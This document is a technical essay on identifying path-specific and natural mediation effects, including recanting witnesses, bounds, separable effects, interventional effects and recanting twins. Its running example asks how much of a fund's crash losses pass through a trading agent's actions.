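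Some patients are keener on medical treatment than others. In the first study, keenness affects who uses the clinic, and therefore eyesight, but not who gets the drug. In the second, it affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on eyesight. Neither study has a common cause of drug and eyesight. But the patients who would choose the drug in the second study are also the ones who would use the clinic in the first, so the mediation formula gives the wrong answer. An experiment that randomised both the study and the drug would not reveal the error.

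A trading agent could easily be in the same position. Suppose on ordinary days it tends to sell shares that many other funds also own, and this crowding has no effect on ordinary losses. In a crash the agent reacts only to prices, but crowded shares fall further because everyone sells them at once. A crash then does the most damage on days when the agent would have sold even without a crash, yet neither the ordinary days nor the crash days show any confounding. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) also gives an applied case in which the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of mediator and outcome.

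Anyone who rejects cross-world independence can still compute limits. For a binary mediator and a binary outcome, Robins and colleagues derive the narrowest possible range. With the fund's numbers, P(Y(1, A(0)) = 1) lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The necessary indirect effect is then between 0.18 and 0.38, or 32 to 68 percent of the total effect, compared with 43 percent under cross-world independence. The sufficient indirect effect lies between −0.12 and 0.28, so even its sign is unknown without the assumption. These limits still require that there are no ordinary hidden common causes. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that some earlier bounds drop that requirement too.

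It seems better to report the range when the agent's contribution matters to someone outside the fund, because the extra precision of "43 percent" comes entirely from an assumption that the data cannot contradict. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) takes a milder position, keeping the natural effects because they are widely used but treating them as descriptive rather than as a guide to action.

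### Omitted mediators as the source of the trouble

In *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, Lai, Yu and Huang (2025) try to make the assumption more concrete by attributing violations of it to a mediator omitted from the model.

Suppose the crash triggers a margin call, a broker's demand for more cash. Reading the demand makes the agent more likely to sell, and the fund also has to sell other assets at bad prices to meet it. The log doesn't include the margin call, even though it is part of the agent's input. The size of the call depends on how much the fund has borrowed, which is the same with or without the crash. Borrowing therefore affects both the call the agent would have read without the crash and the losses the call causes with it, which links A(0) to Y(1, a). Even if the log included the call, adjusting for it would not remove this link, because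 the log would contain only the call that actually occurred.

Lai and colleagues propose treating mediators the way researchers already treat confounders, by including enough of them and then using a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a missing one would have to be to change the result. This is useful for deciding what an agent's log should contain. But because the margin call affects both routes, adding it replaces the effect the fund first asked about with several narrower ones. To recover the original effect, Lai and colleagues must assume that the call's size with the shock is independent of its size without the shock on the same day, which is implausible when the same debts determine both.

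Their diagnosis also does not quite cover river blindness. The clinic visit is an omitted mediator there, but including it would not help, because keenness would still connect the visit to the choice of drug. Researchers would have to measure keenness, which existed before either study began. Lai and colleagues' argument therefore works only if the model includes every such prior cause, even those that no experiment on the original variables would detect.

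### Splitting the shock in two

Robins and colleagues prefer to change the question to one an experiment can answer. They start from an example like those Pearl used to show why natural direct effects matter. Researchers want to use data from a trial in which some smokers quit to predict the rate of heart attacks if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the toxins of a smoker and the blood pressure of a non-smoker, which is the mixed case Y(1, M(0)).

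In the story, smoking has two components, nicotine and the other toxins, which always occur together in the existing data but which a manufacturer could separate. The mixed case becomes an ordinary outcome in a single world, with nicotine set to 0, the other toxins set to 1, and no intervention on blood pressure. Researchers call the effects of such components separable effects.

Data from the existing trial can predict the result of the new one if two conditions hold. The distribution of the mediator must depend only on the first component, and the distribution of the outcome given the mediator must depend only on the second. The prediction is again the mediation formula, but it no longer needs a cross-world assumption. Once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale, a trial can show whether the prediction is wrong.

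Some causes are easier than others to divide into parts with separate effects. Lai and colleagues use a cancer antibody with three binding parts, each of which acts on a different target. But Steen and Vansteelandt find it hard to imagine dividing a job-search workshop into one part that affects only re-employment and another that affects only mental health.

Robins and colleagues do not discuss software agents, but a data feed seems to make the division unusually clean. One component of the shock reaches the market, and another reaches the agent through its feed. The two always agree in the fund's log, but an experimenter can separate them by showing the agent an ordinary morning's prices during a crash.

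Without controlling the market, the fund could toss a coin on each crash day to decide whether the agent gets the true feed or the ordinary one. The difference in loss rates between the two groups of days is the necessary indirect effect. The fund would not have to assume cross-world independence or record what the agent did, and private signals would not bias the result. In the earlier example, where a broker's message drove both the sales and the apparent losses, large losses would follow on 68 percent of crash days with either feed, so the fund would correctly find that the agent's reaction to the prices had contributed nothing.

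The experiment has two conditions of its own. The feed must affect the loss only through the agent's action, which fails if an automatic risk limit reads the same feed. The crash must also reach the agent only through the feed. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that placebo trials have a similar weakness, because patients can tell from side effects that they are taking the real drug, which changes their expectations. Some trials therefore use active placebos that imitate the side effects.

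A trading agent may likewise notice that its feed shows calm prices while the headlines report a crash or its orders fill at strange prices. It might then stop trading, ask a human for help or start checking its data. It would not have done any of these on an ordinary day, so the experiment no longer measures Y(1, A(0)). A substitute feed that is too simple, such as a flat line, could cause the same problem.

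The fund can partly check for this. If the agent sells on 10 percent of ordinary days, it should also sell on about 10 percent of crash days when it sees ordinary prices. A rate of 25 percent would show that some information about the crash is still reaching the agent, or that the substitute prices are unrealistic. A matching rate is weaker evidence, because the agent could sell equally often but on different days. Robins and colleagues note that no test of averages can rule out such differences between individuals.

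### Chains of hidden common causes

With more variables, hidden causes can link observed variables in a chain, where each variable shares a hidden cause with the next. A district is a set of observed variables linked in this way. In the private-signal example, the agent's action and the loss form a district.

A district is a group of variables whose joint behaviour the data cannot separate. It is recanting if the cause enters it along both a path being measured and a path being blocked, because the cause would then need two values within the same district. The recanting witness is the special case in which both paths enter at the same variable. Steen and Vansteelandt report Ilya Shpitser's 2013 result that, when the total effect is identifiable, the data determine a path-specific effect if there is no recanting district for it.

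There are two ways out. One is to measure the hidden cause, which breaks the district apart. The other is to find a variable that carries the whole of the shock's effect on the agent and shares no hidden cause with the action or the loss. The content of the feed, L, might be such a variable. The fund could then ignore the agent's action and compute

P(Y(1, A(0)) = 1) = Σ_l P(Y = 1 | E = 1, L = l) P(L = l | E = 0),

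even with a private signal. For this it needs some crash days on which the feed showed ordinary prices, perhaps because of a delay. Those delays must be unrelated to the severity of the crash, which is doubtful if heavy trading is what slows the feed down.

Even when the average effect over all days is identifiable, the effect for a particular kind of day may not be. Malinsky and colleagues give a graph with hidden variables in which the data determine the distribution of the mixed outcome for the whole population but not within levels of a measured covariate. A fund in that position could compute its agent's contribution to losses over the year but not for the most volatile days.

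## The recanting witness: one variable feeding several paths

Adjusting for a common cause of the agent's action and the loss works only if the shock does not affect that common cause. The job-search trial may not meet this condition, because the workshops may raise participants' confidence, which may help them find work and also ease depression directly. If researchers ignore confidence, it confounds the link between re-employment and depression. But Steen and Vansteelandt explain that adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, because some of the workshops' influence on re-employment runs through confidence.

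The effect through re-employment requires two values of each participant's confidence. The value it would have after a workshop must influence re-employment, and the value it would have without one must influence depression directly. Avin and colleagues named such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their testimony, it has one value on one path and a different value on another.

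Their criterion works on any causal graph. Once we have selected the arrows that carry the change, a path is active if it uses only selected arrows and blocked otherwise. A variable R, other than the cause itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains

- an active path from the cause to R,
- an active path from R to the outcome, and
- a blocked path from R to the outcome.

The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia as a side effect. Researchers who want to know how AZT combines with antibiotics block the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The patient would need to have the pneumonia that AZT causes but receive the antibiotics that doctors would have prescribed without AZT.

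The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness. The headaches that AZT causes influence survival only through painkillers, so researchers need to assign them only one value, the one they would have had without AZT. Researchers can therefore study how AZT combines with painkillers but not how it combines with antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues prove that if there is a witness, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. They also prove that those experiments do determine the effect if there is no witness and the noise terms are independent. Steen and Vansteelandt add that observational data are also enough in the second case if the graph has no hidden variables.

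### Moving the block back to the cause

The proof of the positive theorem uses two rules for changing which arrows are blocked without changing the effect. First, if every arrow out of a variable is blocked, we can unblock them and block every arrow into that variable instead. Either way, everything downstream receives the value the variable would have had without the cause. Second, we can unblock an arrow if every path from the cause through it is already blocked at an earlier arrow.

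For the painkillers, the block starts on the arrow from painkillers to survival. It moves up to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, and then to the arrow from AZT to headaches. For the antibiotics, it moves up one step, to the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics, and stops there because the other arrow out of pneumonia is active.

If there is no witness, the blocks always end up on arrows that leave the cause. Each variable then needs only one value, and independent noise lets us multiply the probabilities. Write Y(1, h) for survival when the patient takes AZT and we set headaches to h, and H(0) for the patient's headaches without AZT. The mixed case for painkillers is

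P(Y(1, H(0)) = 1) = Σ_h P(Y(1, h) = 1) P(H(0) = h),

and ordinary experiments can supply both factors.

To define an identifiable effect, we therefore choose one value of the cause for each arrow that leaves it. Robins and colleagues call such effects edge-consistent. In the job-search trial, where confidence is the witness, the workshops can ease depression by four paths: directly, through re-employment alone, through confidence alone, and through confidence and then re-employment. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) reports that, for a graph of this shape, the data determine the effect along each of the first two paths. They determine only the sum of the effects along the last two, because both paths begin with the arrow from the workshops to confidence.

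Defining the effect through re-employment alone still requires choosing the value at which to hold the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) holds it at its value without the treatment, while *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) holds it at its value with the treatment. The two effects can differ if the witness changes how strongly the mediator affects the outcome.

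### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

To prove the negative theorem, Avin and colleagues construct two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about a path-specific effect. The cause Z affects R, which affects the outcome Y both directly and through a third variable, V. Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. R depends on Z and on a noise term u, which is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The models differ only in the equation for R:

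| u | Model 1: R(0) | Model 1: R(1) | Model 2: R(0) | Model 2: R(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In model 1, changing Z from 0 to 1 reverses R in every case. In model 2, the same change switches R from 1 to 0 in one case out of three and has no effect on R in the others. In both models, V equals R, and Y is 1 if V is 1, R is 1, or a fair coin lands heads.

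In both models, R = 1 two thirds of the time when an experimenter sets Z to 0, and one third of the time when the experimenter sets Z to 1. The equations for V and Y are also the same in both models, so setting R or V directly reveals no difference either. The probability that Y = 1 is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 when Z is 0, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 when Z is 1. The total effect of Z on Y is therefore −1/6 in both models.

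The effect through V alone keeps the path Z → R → V → Y active and blocks the arrow R → Y, so V receives R(1) while Y receives R(0) directly. Y is certain to be 1 if either R(0) or R(1) is 1, and otherwise depends on the coin. In model 1, every row of the table has a 1 in one of the two columns, so the probability that Y = 1 is 1 and the effect is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. In model 2, the third row has no 1, so the probability is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 and the effect is 5/6 − 5/6 = 0.

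The two answers are the extremes. R(0) is 1 in two thirds of cases, so between two thirds and all of the cases have a 1 in at least one of the two columns. Any other model with the same graph, the same equations for V and Y, and the same experimental results would give an effect between 0 and 1/6.

The general formula for the mixed case shows where the difference comes from:

Σ P(Y(r, v) = 1) P(V(r′) = v) P(R(0) = r, R(1) = r′),

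where the sum runs over r, r′ and v. Experiments can measure the first two factors. The third is the joint probability of R's values with and without the cause, in the same case. An experiment can show how often R(0) is 1 and how often R(1) is 1, but not how often the two coincide.

Larger graphs reduce to this four-variable graph. We move the blocks up until one of them stops at an arrow out of a witness, then unblock all the others. Avin and colleagues show that unblocking the others cannot make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. We then merge the remaining variables until only the four-variable graph is left. Because the effect in that graph is not identifiable, the effect in the original graph cannot have been identifiable either.

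### Why more data does not help

A larger sample would not distinguish the two models, because both already match exactly the probabilities it would measure. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give the joint probability of one variable under two treatments as an example of a quantity that experiments cannot determine without further assumptions. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) makes the same distinction when planning a study. Its list of candidate experiments includes the probability that physical activity causes diabetes in a person who would otherwise not have had it. No trial can measure this probability, so the paper enters it as an assumption. It marks the four other candidates as feasible trials.

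A simulator that can rerun a case with the same noise reveals both R(0) and R(1) for that case, but only in the simulated world. Models 1 and 2 could be two simulators of the same market that both reproduce every experiment on it perfectly, yet they would still give effects of 1/6 and 0. An effect computed in a simulator is therefore only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions about how individual cases respond, and calibration to real data cannot check those assumptions. This problem does not arise when the simulated environment is itself the object of study, as in a test of a software agent.

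### A market state that the agent and prices both respond to

A recanting witness can easily arise at a fund. Suppose the shock, E, is the failure of a large bank, and the agent learns of it only through the state of the market, S, which is either calm (0) or disorderly (1). Later prices and the loss, Y, also depend on S. The path through the agent is E → S → A → Y, and the path to block is E → S → Y. S is a recanting witness because both paths run through it.

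Suppose the market is disorderly on 70 percent of days with a bank failure and 30 percent of days without one. The earlier numbers for the shock now apply to the market state, so the probability of a large loss is 0.12 in a calm market and 0.68 in a disorderly one. It is 0.44 in a disorderly market where the agent acts as if the market were calm, and 0.24 in a calm market where the agent acts as if it were disorderly. A bank failure raises the overall probability of a large loss from 0.288 to 0.512, a total effect of 0.224.

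To find the agent's part, we need to know what the state would have been on the same day both with and without the failure. Let t be the share of days on which the market would be disorderly either way. All that the data reveal about t is that it lies between 0 and 0.3. Averaging over the possible pairs of states gives 0.300 + 0.12t when only the agent responds to the failure, and 0.380 + 0.12t when only the market does. The agent's contribution follows:

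| | t = 0 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient indirect effect | 0.012 (5%) | 0.048 (21%) |
| Necessary indirect effect | 0.132 (59%) | 0.096 (43%) |

At t = 0.3, a bank failure never calms a market, and the shares are the same as in the original example. At t = 0, the failure calms every market that would otherwise have been disorderly, perhaps because the exchange halts trading or the central bank steps in. That extreme is hard to believe, but a value somewhat below 0.3 is plausible, and the fund cannot find out which value is right.

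Showing the agent a false price feed doesn't solve the problem either. This is an example of what *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls counterfactual randomization. Measuring the effect through the agent would require feeding it the state that this particular day would have had without the failure, which nobody knows. Feeding the agent the state from a randomly chosen ordinary day measures a different quantity.

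Splitting the shock into two components also fails if both components affect the witness, S. Robins and colleagues point out that when only one component is present, S takes neither the value it has with the whole shock nor the value it has with no shock.

### Taking the market state as the cause

The fund can avoid the recanting witness by asking about the effect of the market state S instead of the effect of the bank failure. S has two paths to the loss, S → Y and S → A → Y, and each starts with its own arrow. As in the original example, the mediation formula gives the agent's part of the total effect of 0.56 as 0.12 or 0.24, depending on the order.

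This is a different question because it compares a disorderly market with a calm one, whatever caused the disorder. It therefore covers the 30 percent of ordinary days on which the market is disorderly without a bank failure. A fund that wants to retrain its agent may well prefer this question, since the agent reacts to the market's condition and not to its cause. An insurer whose contract covers only losses from bank failures would still need the original question.

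One answer can be converted into the other by multiplication only if t = 0.3. The bank failure raises the probability of a disorderly market by 0.4, so the agent's part of the failure's effect is then 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048. This figure is too high if failures sometimes calm the market, because on those days the agent's response lowers the probability of a loss by 0.24, twice the increase of 0.12 on days when a failure makes the market disorderly.

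Changing the cause can also leave out part of the agent's behaviour. If the agent reads about the bank failure in the headlines and sells before the market moves, that sale is not an effect of S. The failure then affects both S and A, so the fund has to adjust for it as a confounder, which removes the headlines' contribution from the result.

### Loops between agent and environment

Moving the cause works for a single decision, but most agents act repeatedly. In the equations that Triantafyllou and colleagues use for sequential decisions, each action depends on the current state, and each new state depends on the previous state and the previous action:

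- A_t = f(S_t, noise)
- S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, noise)

Every state has one arrow to the agent's next action and another to the next state. Suppose the agent trades once a minute for six hours, and we want the effect of the first minute's market state along all paths that include at least one of the agent's actions. The path to block runs from state to state without passing through an action. The second minute's state lies both on this path and on paths through the agent, so it is a recanting witness. The same is true of every later state up to the last of the 360 decisions, so there are 359 witnesses.

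If we move the cause to the second minute, the state in the third minute is still a witness. The problem disappears only when the cause is the state just before the last decision, and the result then describes one minute of trading. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the criterion to prove a similar impossibility result for several agents.

The first state has only two arrows leaving it, one to the first action and one to the second state. If the noise is independent, the rule about arrows leaving the cause lets the fund identify the effect through the first action, including all the later trades that this action leads to. That effect excludes the agent's later reactions to the market's own movements, which may be most of what the fund wants to know.

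Language-model agents can have even more witnesses, because the result of a tool call usually stays in the message history and can influence every later decision. Such a result is a witness when measuring how much of an earlier event's effect passed through only one of those decisions.

### Assumptions that remove the problem

Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models even when there is a recanting witness. The effect along a path is then the product of the coefficients on its arrows. If Z lowers R by 2, each unit of R raises V by 3, and each unit of V raises Y by 0.5, the effect through V is −2 × 3 × 0.5 = −3. How R(0) and R(1) are related in individual cases doesn't matter, because Y is a sum of separate contributions from V and R.

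A weaker condition than full linearity is enough. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele (2012), in *On Identification of Natural Direct Effects when a Confounder of the Mediator*, show that natural direct effects are identifiable if the mediator and the witness do not interact in their effect on the average outcome. The two-model example violates this condition because V affects Y only when R is 0. If the probability of Y were instead 0.2 + 0.3V + 0.3R, the effect through V would be 0.3 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.1 in both models.

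This condition has the advantage that the witness can take any number of values. The fund can also check the condition against its data. It fails here because a sale adds 0.2 to the probability of a large loss in a calm market and 0.4 in a disorderly one. The resulting interaction of 0.12 multiplies t in the formulas above. A fund with a small interaction could manage with only a rough idea of t.

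Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele also prove that the natural direct effect is identifiable if there is a single binary witness and the cause can change it in only one direction. This assumption, called monotonicity, picks out model 2, in which Z never turns R on, and sets t to 0.3 for the fund. Data can refute monotonicity, for instance by showing that bank failures make disorderly markets less common, but cannot confirm it, since model 1 violates it and fits every experiment as well as model 2 does. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) describes Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele's conditions as testable, which is true of monotonicity only in this weak sense.

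Monotonicity is also much less useful when the witness has more than two values. *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* finds that with three levels the effects still depend on an unknown quantity, which researchers have to vary in a sensitivity analysis. With k levels, monotonicity leaves k(k + 1)/2 possible pairs of values, and the data supply 2k − 1 independent constraints on their probabilities. The number of undetermined quantities is therefore zero for two levels, one for three and 36 for ten. A market state made up of prices, volumes and open orders has far more than ten levels.

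A stronger assumption, rank preservation, works for any number of levels. It lets the cause shift the witness but not change the order of cases, so the tenth most disorderly day without a bank failure would also be the tenth most disorderly with one. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* considers this unlikely in the social and health sciences, because it does not allow individuals to respond differently to the same cause. It seems just as unlikely in markets, since a bank failure would do more harm on some days than on others, depending on who holds the bank's debt.

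Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on a related but weaker condition, noise monotonicity, which means that when a variable's direct causes are held fixed, raising its noise never lowers its value. They prove that this condition makes their counterfactual effects identifiable, and that a model that satisfies it can reproduce any distribution of states and actions. A good fit to the log is therefore no evidence that the condition holds.

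## Measures that remain estimable when a witness is present

The fund's data do not determine one number, t, which is the share of days on which the market would be disorderly whether or not a bank failed. Researchers can either change the question so that its answer does not depend on t, or keep the question and calculate the answer for every possible value of t.

### Keeping the witness's paths together

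The mildest change is to keep the paths that run through the witness together, as with confidence in the job-search trial. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for such groupings. If e is the value of the cause that reaches the outcome directly, e″ the value that reaches the agent directly and e′ the value that reaches the market state S, the probability of a large loss is

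Σ P(Y = 1 | E = e, S = s, A = a) P(A = a | E = e″, S = s) P(S = s | E = e′),

summed over s and a. S needs only one value, so t drops out. The formula still requires independent noise and no hidden common causes.

The drawback is that the fund cannot put all the paths through the agent in one group, because S would then belong to two groups.

In the bank-failure example, the whole effect of 0.224 runs through S, so this method does not separate anything. The method becomes useful if the agent also reads the news. Suppose headlines about a failure raise the probability of a sale by 0.2 in either market state. The headlines add 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.052 to the probability of a large loss when the market is as it is on days without a failure, whatever t is. They add 0.068 when the market is as it is on failure days.

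The order of switching matters here as it did with one mediator, but there are many more possible orders. Daniel and colleagues count 24 ways to divide a total effect among the four paths through and around two mediators, and their formula gives 40,320 ways for three. The choice among them matters little when interactions are weak. In their data on 1,275 Russian men, heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by about 7.6 mmHg. The part that ran through a liver enzyme but not body mass was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg in all eight versions of that effect.

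### Giving the agent a randomly drawn action

VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed a larger change in 2014. Their randomised interventional effects replace the action the agent would have taken on a given day with one drawn at random from its actions on many days. Write G(e) for an action drawn from days with E = e. The interventional indirect effect is

P(Y(1, G(1)) = 1) − P(Y(1, G(0)) = 1),

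and each term follows from

P(Y(e, G(e′)) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | E = e, S = s, A = a) P(S = s | E = e) P(A = a | E = e′).

This requires consistency, positivity and no hidden common causes, though S may be a measured common cause of the action and the loss. It does not require cross-world independence. If the fund has recorded facts about each day that were settled before the failure, such as the previous day's volatility, it makes the draws from days that were alike in those respects.

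The fund's agent sells on 52 percent of failure days and 28 percent of other days. On failure days the probability of a large loss is 0.31 if the agent has to hold and 0.65 if it has to sell. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.082.

The interventional effect of 0.082 is too low for every possible t, because the natural effect it replaces, the necessary indirect effect, lies between 0.096 and 0.132. It is too low because the real agent sells mainly when the market is disorderly and a sale does the most harm, while the random draw produces sales equally often but regardless of the state of the market. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* traces the difference to how the effects are defined, with natural effects defined for individuals and interventional effects for groups of individuals with the same measured characteristics.

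The interventional direct and indirect effects also need not sum to the total effect. They sum to the effect the cause would have if the mediator were random both with and without it. A variant by Lok, which Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, call the organic effect, avoids this by randomising only the mixed case:

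P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(1, G(0)) = 1) = 0.512 − 0.405 = 0.107.

The fund could measure this quantity with the false-feed experiment by showing the agent the market state from a randomly chosen day without a failure. The result equals the necessary indirect effect when t = 0.21, which is what t would be if the market's states with and without the failure were independent.

Drawing the action only from days with the same market state would keep the agent from selling at the wrong moments, but it would also narrow the effect being measured. *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects*, a teaching guide, explains that an effect defined this way covers only the direct arrow from the cause to the mediator. The fund's agent reacts to a disorderly market the same way whether or not a bank has failed, so this effect would be zero.

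### An effect that no single case shows

The main objection to interventional indirect effects is that they can be nonzero even when the cause changes no individual's outcome through the mediator. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero in that case, and calls this the sharp null criterion. Natural indirect effects satisfy it.

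In an example from Yu and colleagues, the treatment switches the mediator on in half of a population, but the mediator has no effect on the outcome there. In the other half, the mediator determines the outcome, but the treatment does not affect the mediator, so the treatment changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. Yet on average, the treatment raises the mediator by 1/2 and the mediator raises the outcome by 1/2. Using random draws of the mediator multiplies these averages, which gives an indirect effect of 1/4. In the fund example, this would be an agent that reacts to bank failures only on days when selling is harmless.

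VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such cases in 2017 but thought they would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", since the two groups must not overlap at all. Miles replies that anyone who relies on this has added an assumption and should state it. Even with that assumption, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when all the individual effects have the same sign. Other assumptions remove these problems completely, but most of them also make the natural effect identifiable, which leaves little reason to use the interventional effect instead.

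Yu and colleagues show that complete separation is only the extreme case of something common. For a randomised treatment and a mediator with two values, the natural indirect effect exceeds the interventional one by

Cov(A(1) − A(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)),

the covariance between how much the cause changes the mediator and how much the mediator changes the outcome. It is nonzero whenever the individuals who respond most to the treatment also gain or lose most from responding. For the fund it is 0.050 − 0.12t, which is positive for every possible t. In simulations, Yu and colleagues also found a range of settings in which the natural and interventional effects had opposite signs.

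They propose testing for the discrepancy by comparing the total effect with its randomised version, since both are estimable. If the two differ, at least one of the natural effects must differ from its substitute. They applied the test to an American experiment that gave families housing vouchers, with neighbourhood poverty and the number of moves as mediators and mental health as the outcome. The total effect was 0.084 and the randomised version 0.002, so the interventional effects left out nearly all of the total effect. They call these estimates purely illustrative, and one of the two confidence intervals for the difference does not contain the estimated difference.

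The test can reject the substitute, but a substitute that passes can still give wrong direct and indirect effects. In the fund's case, the total effect is 0.224 in both versions because the errors in the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly. The fund would find no difference if it ran the test, although its estimate of the indirect effect would be too low by 0.014 to 0.050.

### Recanting twins

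Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, randomises the witness instead of the mediator. He starts from audit studies, in which researchers send employers the same CV under different names. This changes the information that reaches the decision-maker but not the applicant. Díaz's information-transfer interventions likewise change the information passed along an arrow without changing the variable it comes from.

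One kind of measure replaces the cause's value with a random draw of that value along every arrow out of the cause. The association between cause and outcome that disappears measures the causal influence, because any that remains is due to confounding. This suits a shock that comes in many sizes, because nobody has to decide which size counts as "no shock".

The other kind handles the witness. Let T(e) be a market state drawn at random from days with E = e. Díaz and his co-authors call it the recanting twin of the state the day would have had under the other value of E. One path receives the day's own state and the other receives the twin. If Y(s, a) is the outcome in market state s when the agent does a, the effects are

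- agent's path: P(Y(T(0), A(S(1))) = 1) − P(Y(T(0), A(S(0))) = 1) = 0.325 − 0.263 = 0.062
- market's path: P(Y(S(1), A(T(1))) = 1) − P(Y(S(0), A(T(1))) = 1) = 0.487 − 0.325 = 0.162

No single outcome involves both S(0) and S(1), so their joint probability is not needed. Each term is a sum of P(Y = 1 | s, a) weighted by the frequencies of s and a, as in the interventional formula. This assumes positivity and independent noise, given whatever the fund has measured beforehand.

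Díaz adds a remainder that makes the parts sum to the ordinary total effect. The remainder is zero if there is no witness, but it can also be zero when there is one. It is zero for the fund, even though S is a witness.

The sufficient indirect effect, which is the natural effect with the same reference, lies between 0.012 and 0.048, so the twin's 0.062 is too high for every t. The twin's value equals the interventional effect on days without a failure, P(Y(0, G(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, G(0)) = 1). Drawing a random market state, as the twin does, and drawing a random action, as the interventional effect does, generally give different values. They agree here because the failure reaches the agent only through the market state.

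The main argument for twins is that they are supposed to escape Miles's objection. Díaz states as a theorem that the effect for a path is zero whenever the path carries no effect in any individual case. This holds for a witness with two values but can fail for one with three. Suppose half of all days are thinly traded with or without a bank failure, and a sale causes a large loss only on those days. Within the other half, failures raise the share of disorderly days from 10 to 40 percent of all days. The agent sells on 70 percent of disorderly days and 10 percent of all others. A failure never causes a loss through the agent, because on thin days it does not change what the agent sees, and on other days the agent's sales are harmless. But the twin is a thin market half the time regardless of the day's own state, while the agent still reacts to that state. The twin effect is therefore 0.5 ×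 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09. The fund could remove the error if it knew to record in advance which days are thin, and drew twins only among similar days.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, from July 2026, compares recanting-twin effects with natural path-specific effects. The two are equal if the average outcome is linear in the witness and the mediator, with no interaction between them. The paper also simulates nonlinear cases in which the effect along a path can have different signs for different individuals. With a continuous mediator, the two methods ranked the four paths differently in 38 to 60 percent of settings, depending on the types of the other variables. The signs differed in 8 to 28 percent of settings for the path through the witness alone, and in 18 to 37 percent for the path through the witness and then the mediator.

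The parameter values did not come from any real application, so these percentages are not forecasts. When both the witness and the outcome had two values, effects with opposite signs usually differed by less than 0.05. The more useful finding is that the signs disagreed more often as the correlation between the witness's values with and without the cause became more negative. The size of Díaz's remainder did not predict disagreement. For the fund, this correlation can be anything from −1 to 0.43, depending on t, so we cannot tell from the data whether the fund is in the range where disagreement is less common.

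### Sending information along one path

*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) defines a path-specific effect using some philosophers' view that causation is the transfer of information. It splits each equation into a step that collects information from the incoming arrows and a step that processes it. Its path intervention sends a chosen value of the cause along one path while every other arrow carries its actual value. It recomputes the variables on the path with an independent copy of the noise.

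For the agent's path on a day without a bank failure, their π-formula gives

Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) P(S = s | E = 0) P(A = a | S = s*) P(S = s* | E = 1) = 0.325,

where s is the market's real state and s* the state the agent reacts to. The formula works with or without a witness. The fresh noise is what makes this possible, since it lets s and s* vary independently, just as a twin does.

It also means the comparison is no longer about the same day. Sending "no failure" to the agent on a day without a failure should change nothing, but under the π-formula it lowers the probability of a large loss from 0.288 to 0.263, because the agent now reacts to some other day's market. The fund would therefore have to compare two path interventions with each other, which again gives 0.062, rather than comparing one intervention with the log.

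If an effect is not identifiable with a witness in the graph, leaving the witness out does not make it identifiable, because the witness becomes a hidden common cause. Gong and Zhu argue that leaving it out does solve the problem, and they find it odd that measuring a witness can destroy identifiability, since more information should help. One advantage of their definition over nested counterfactuals is that it also covers graphs with loops, although they do not work out how to estimate effects there.

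### A witness that nobody recorded

All these methods assume that the fund has recorded the market state. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, from June 2026, deals with a witness that is missing from the data. It targets the effect that runs along the arrow from the cause straight to the mediator and on to the outcome, so it does not solve the problem of t, although its title could suggest otherwise. For the fund, this effect is the headline route, which is 0.052 in the example above. If the fund had recorded S, it could have estimated this effect with the grouped formula. The paper defines the effect using each individual's own value of the witness, not an independent draw.

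Better records would solve the problem of a hidden witness, but they would not help the fund with a witness that must take two values at once. The proximal method recovers what a record of S would have provided, which does not include t.

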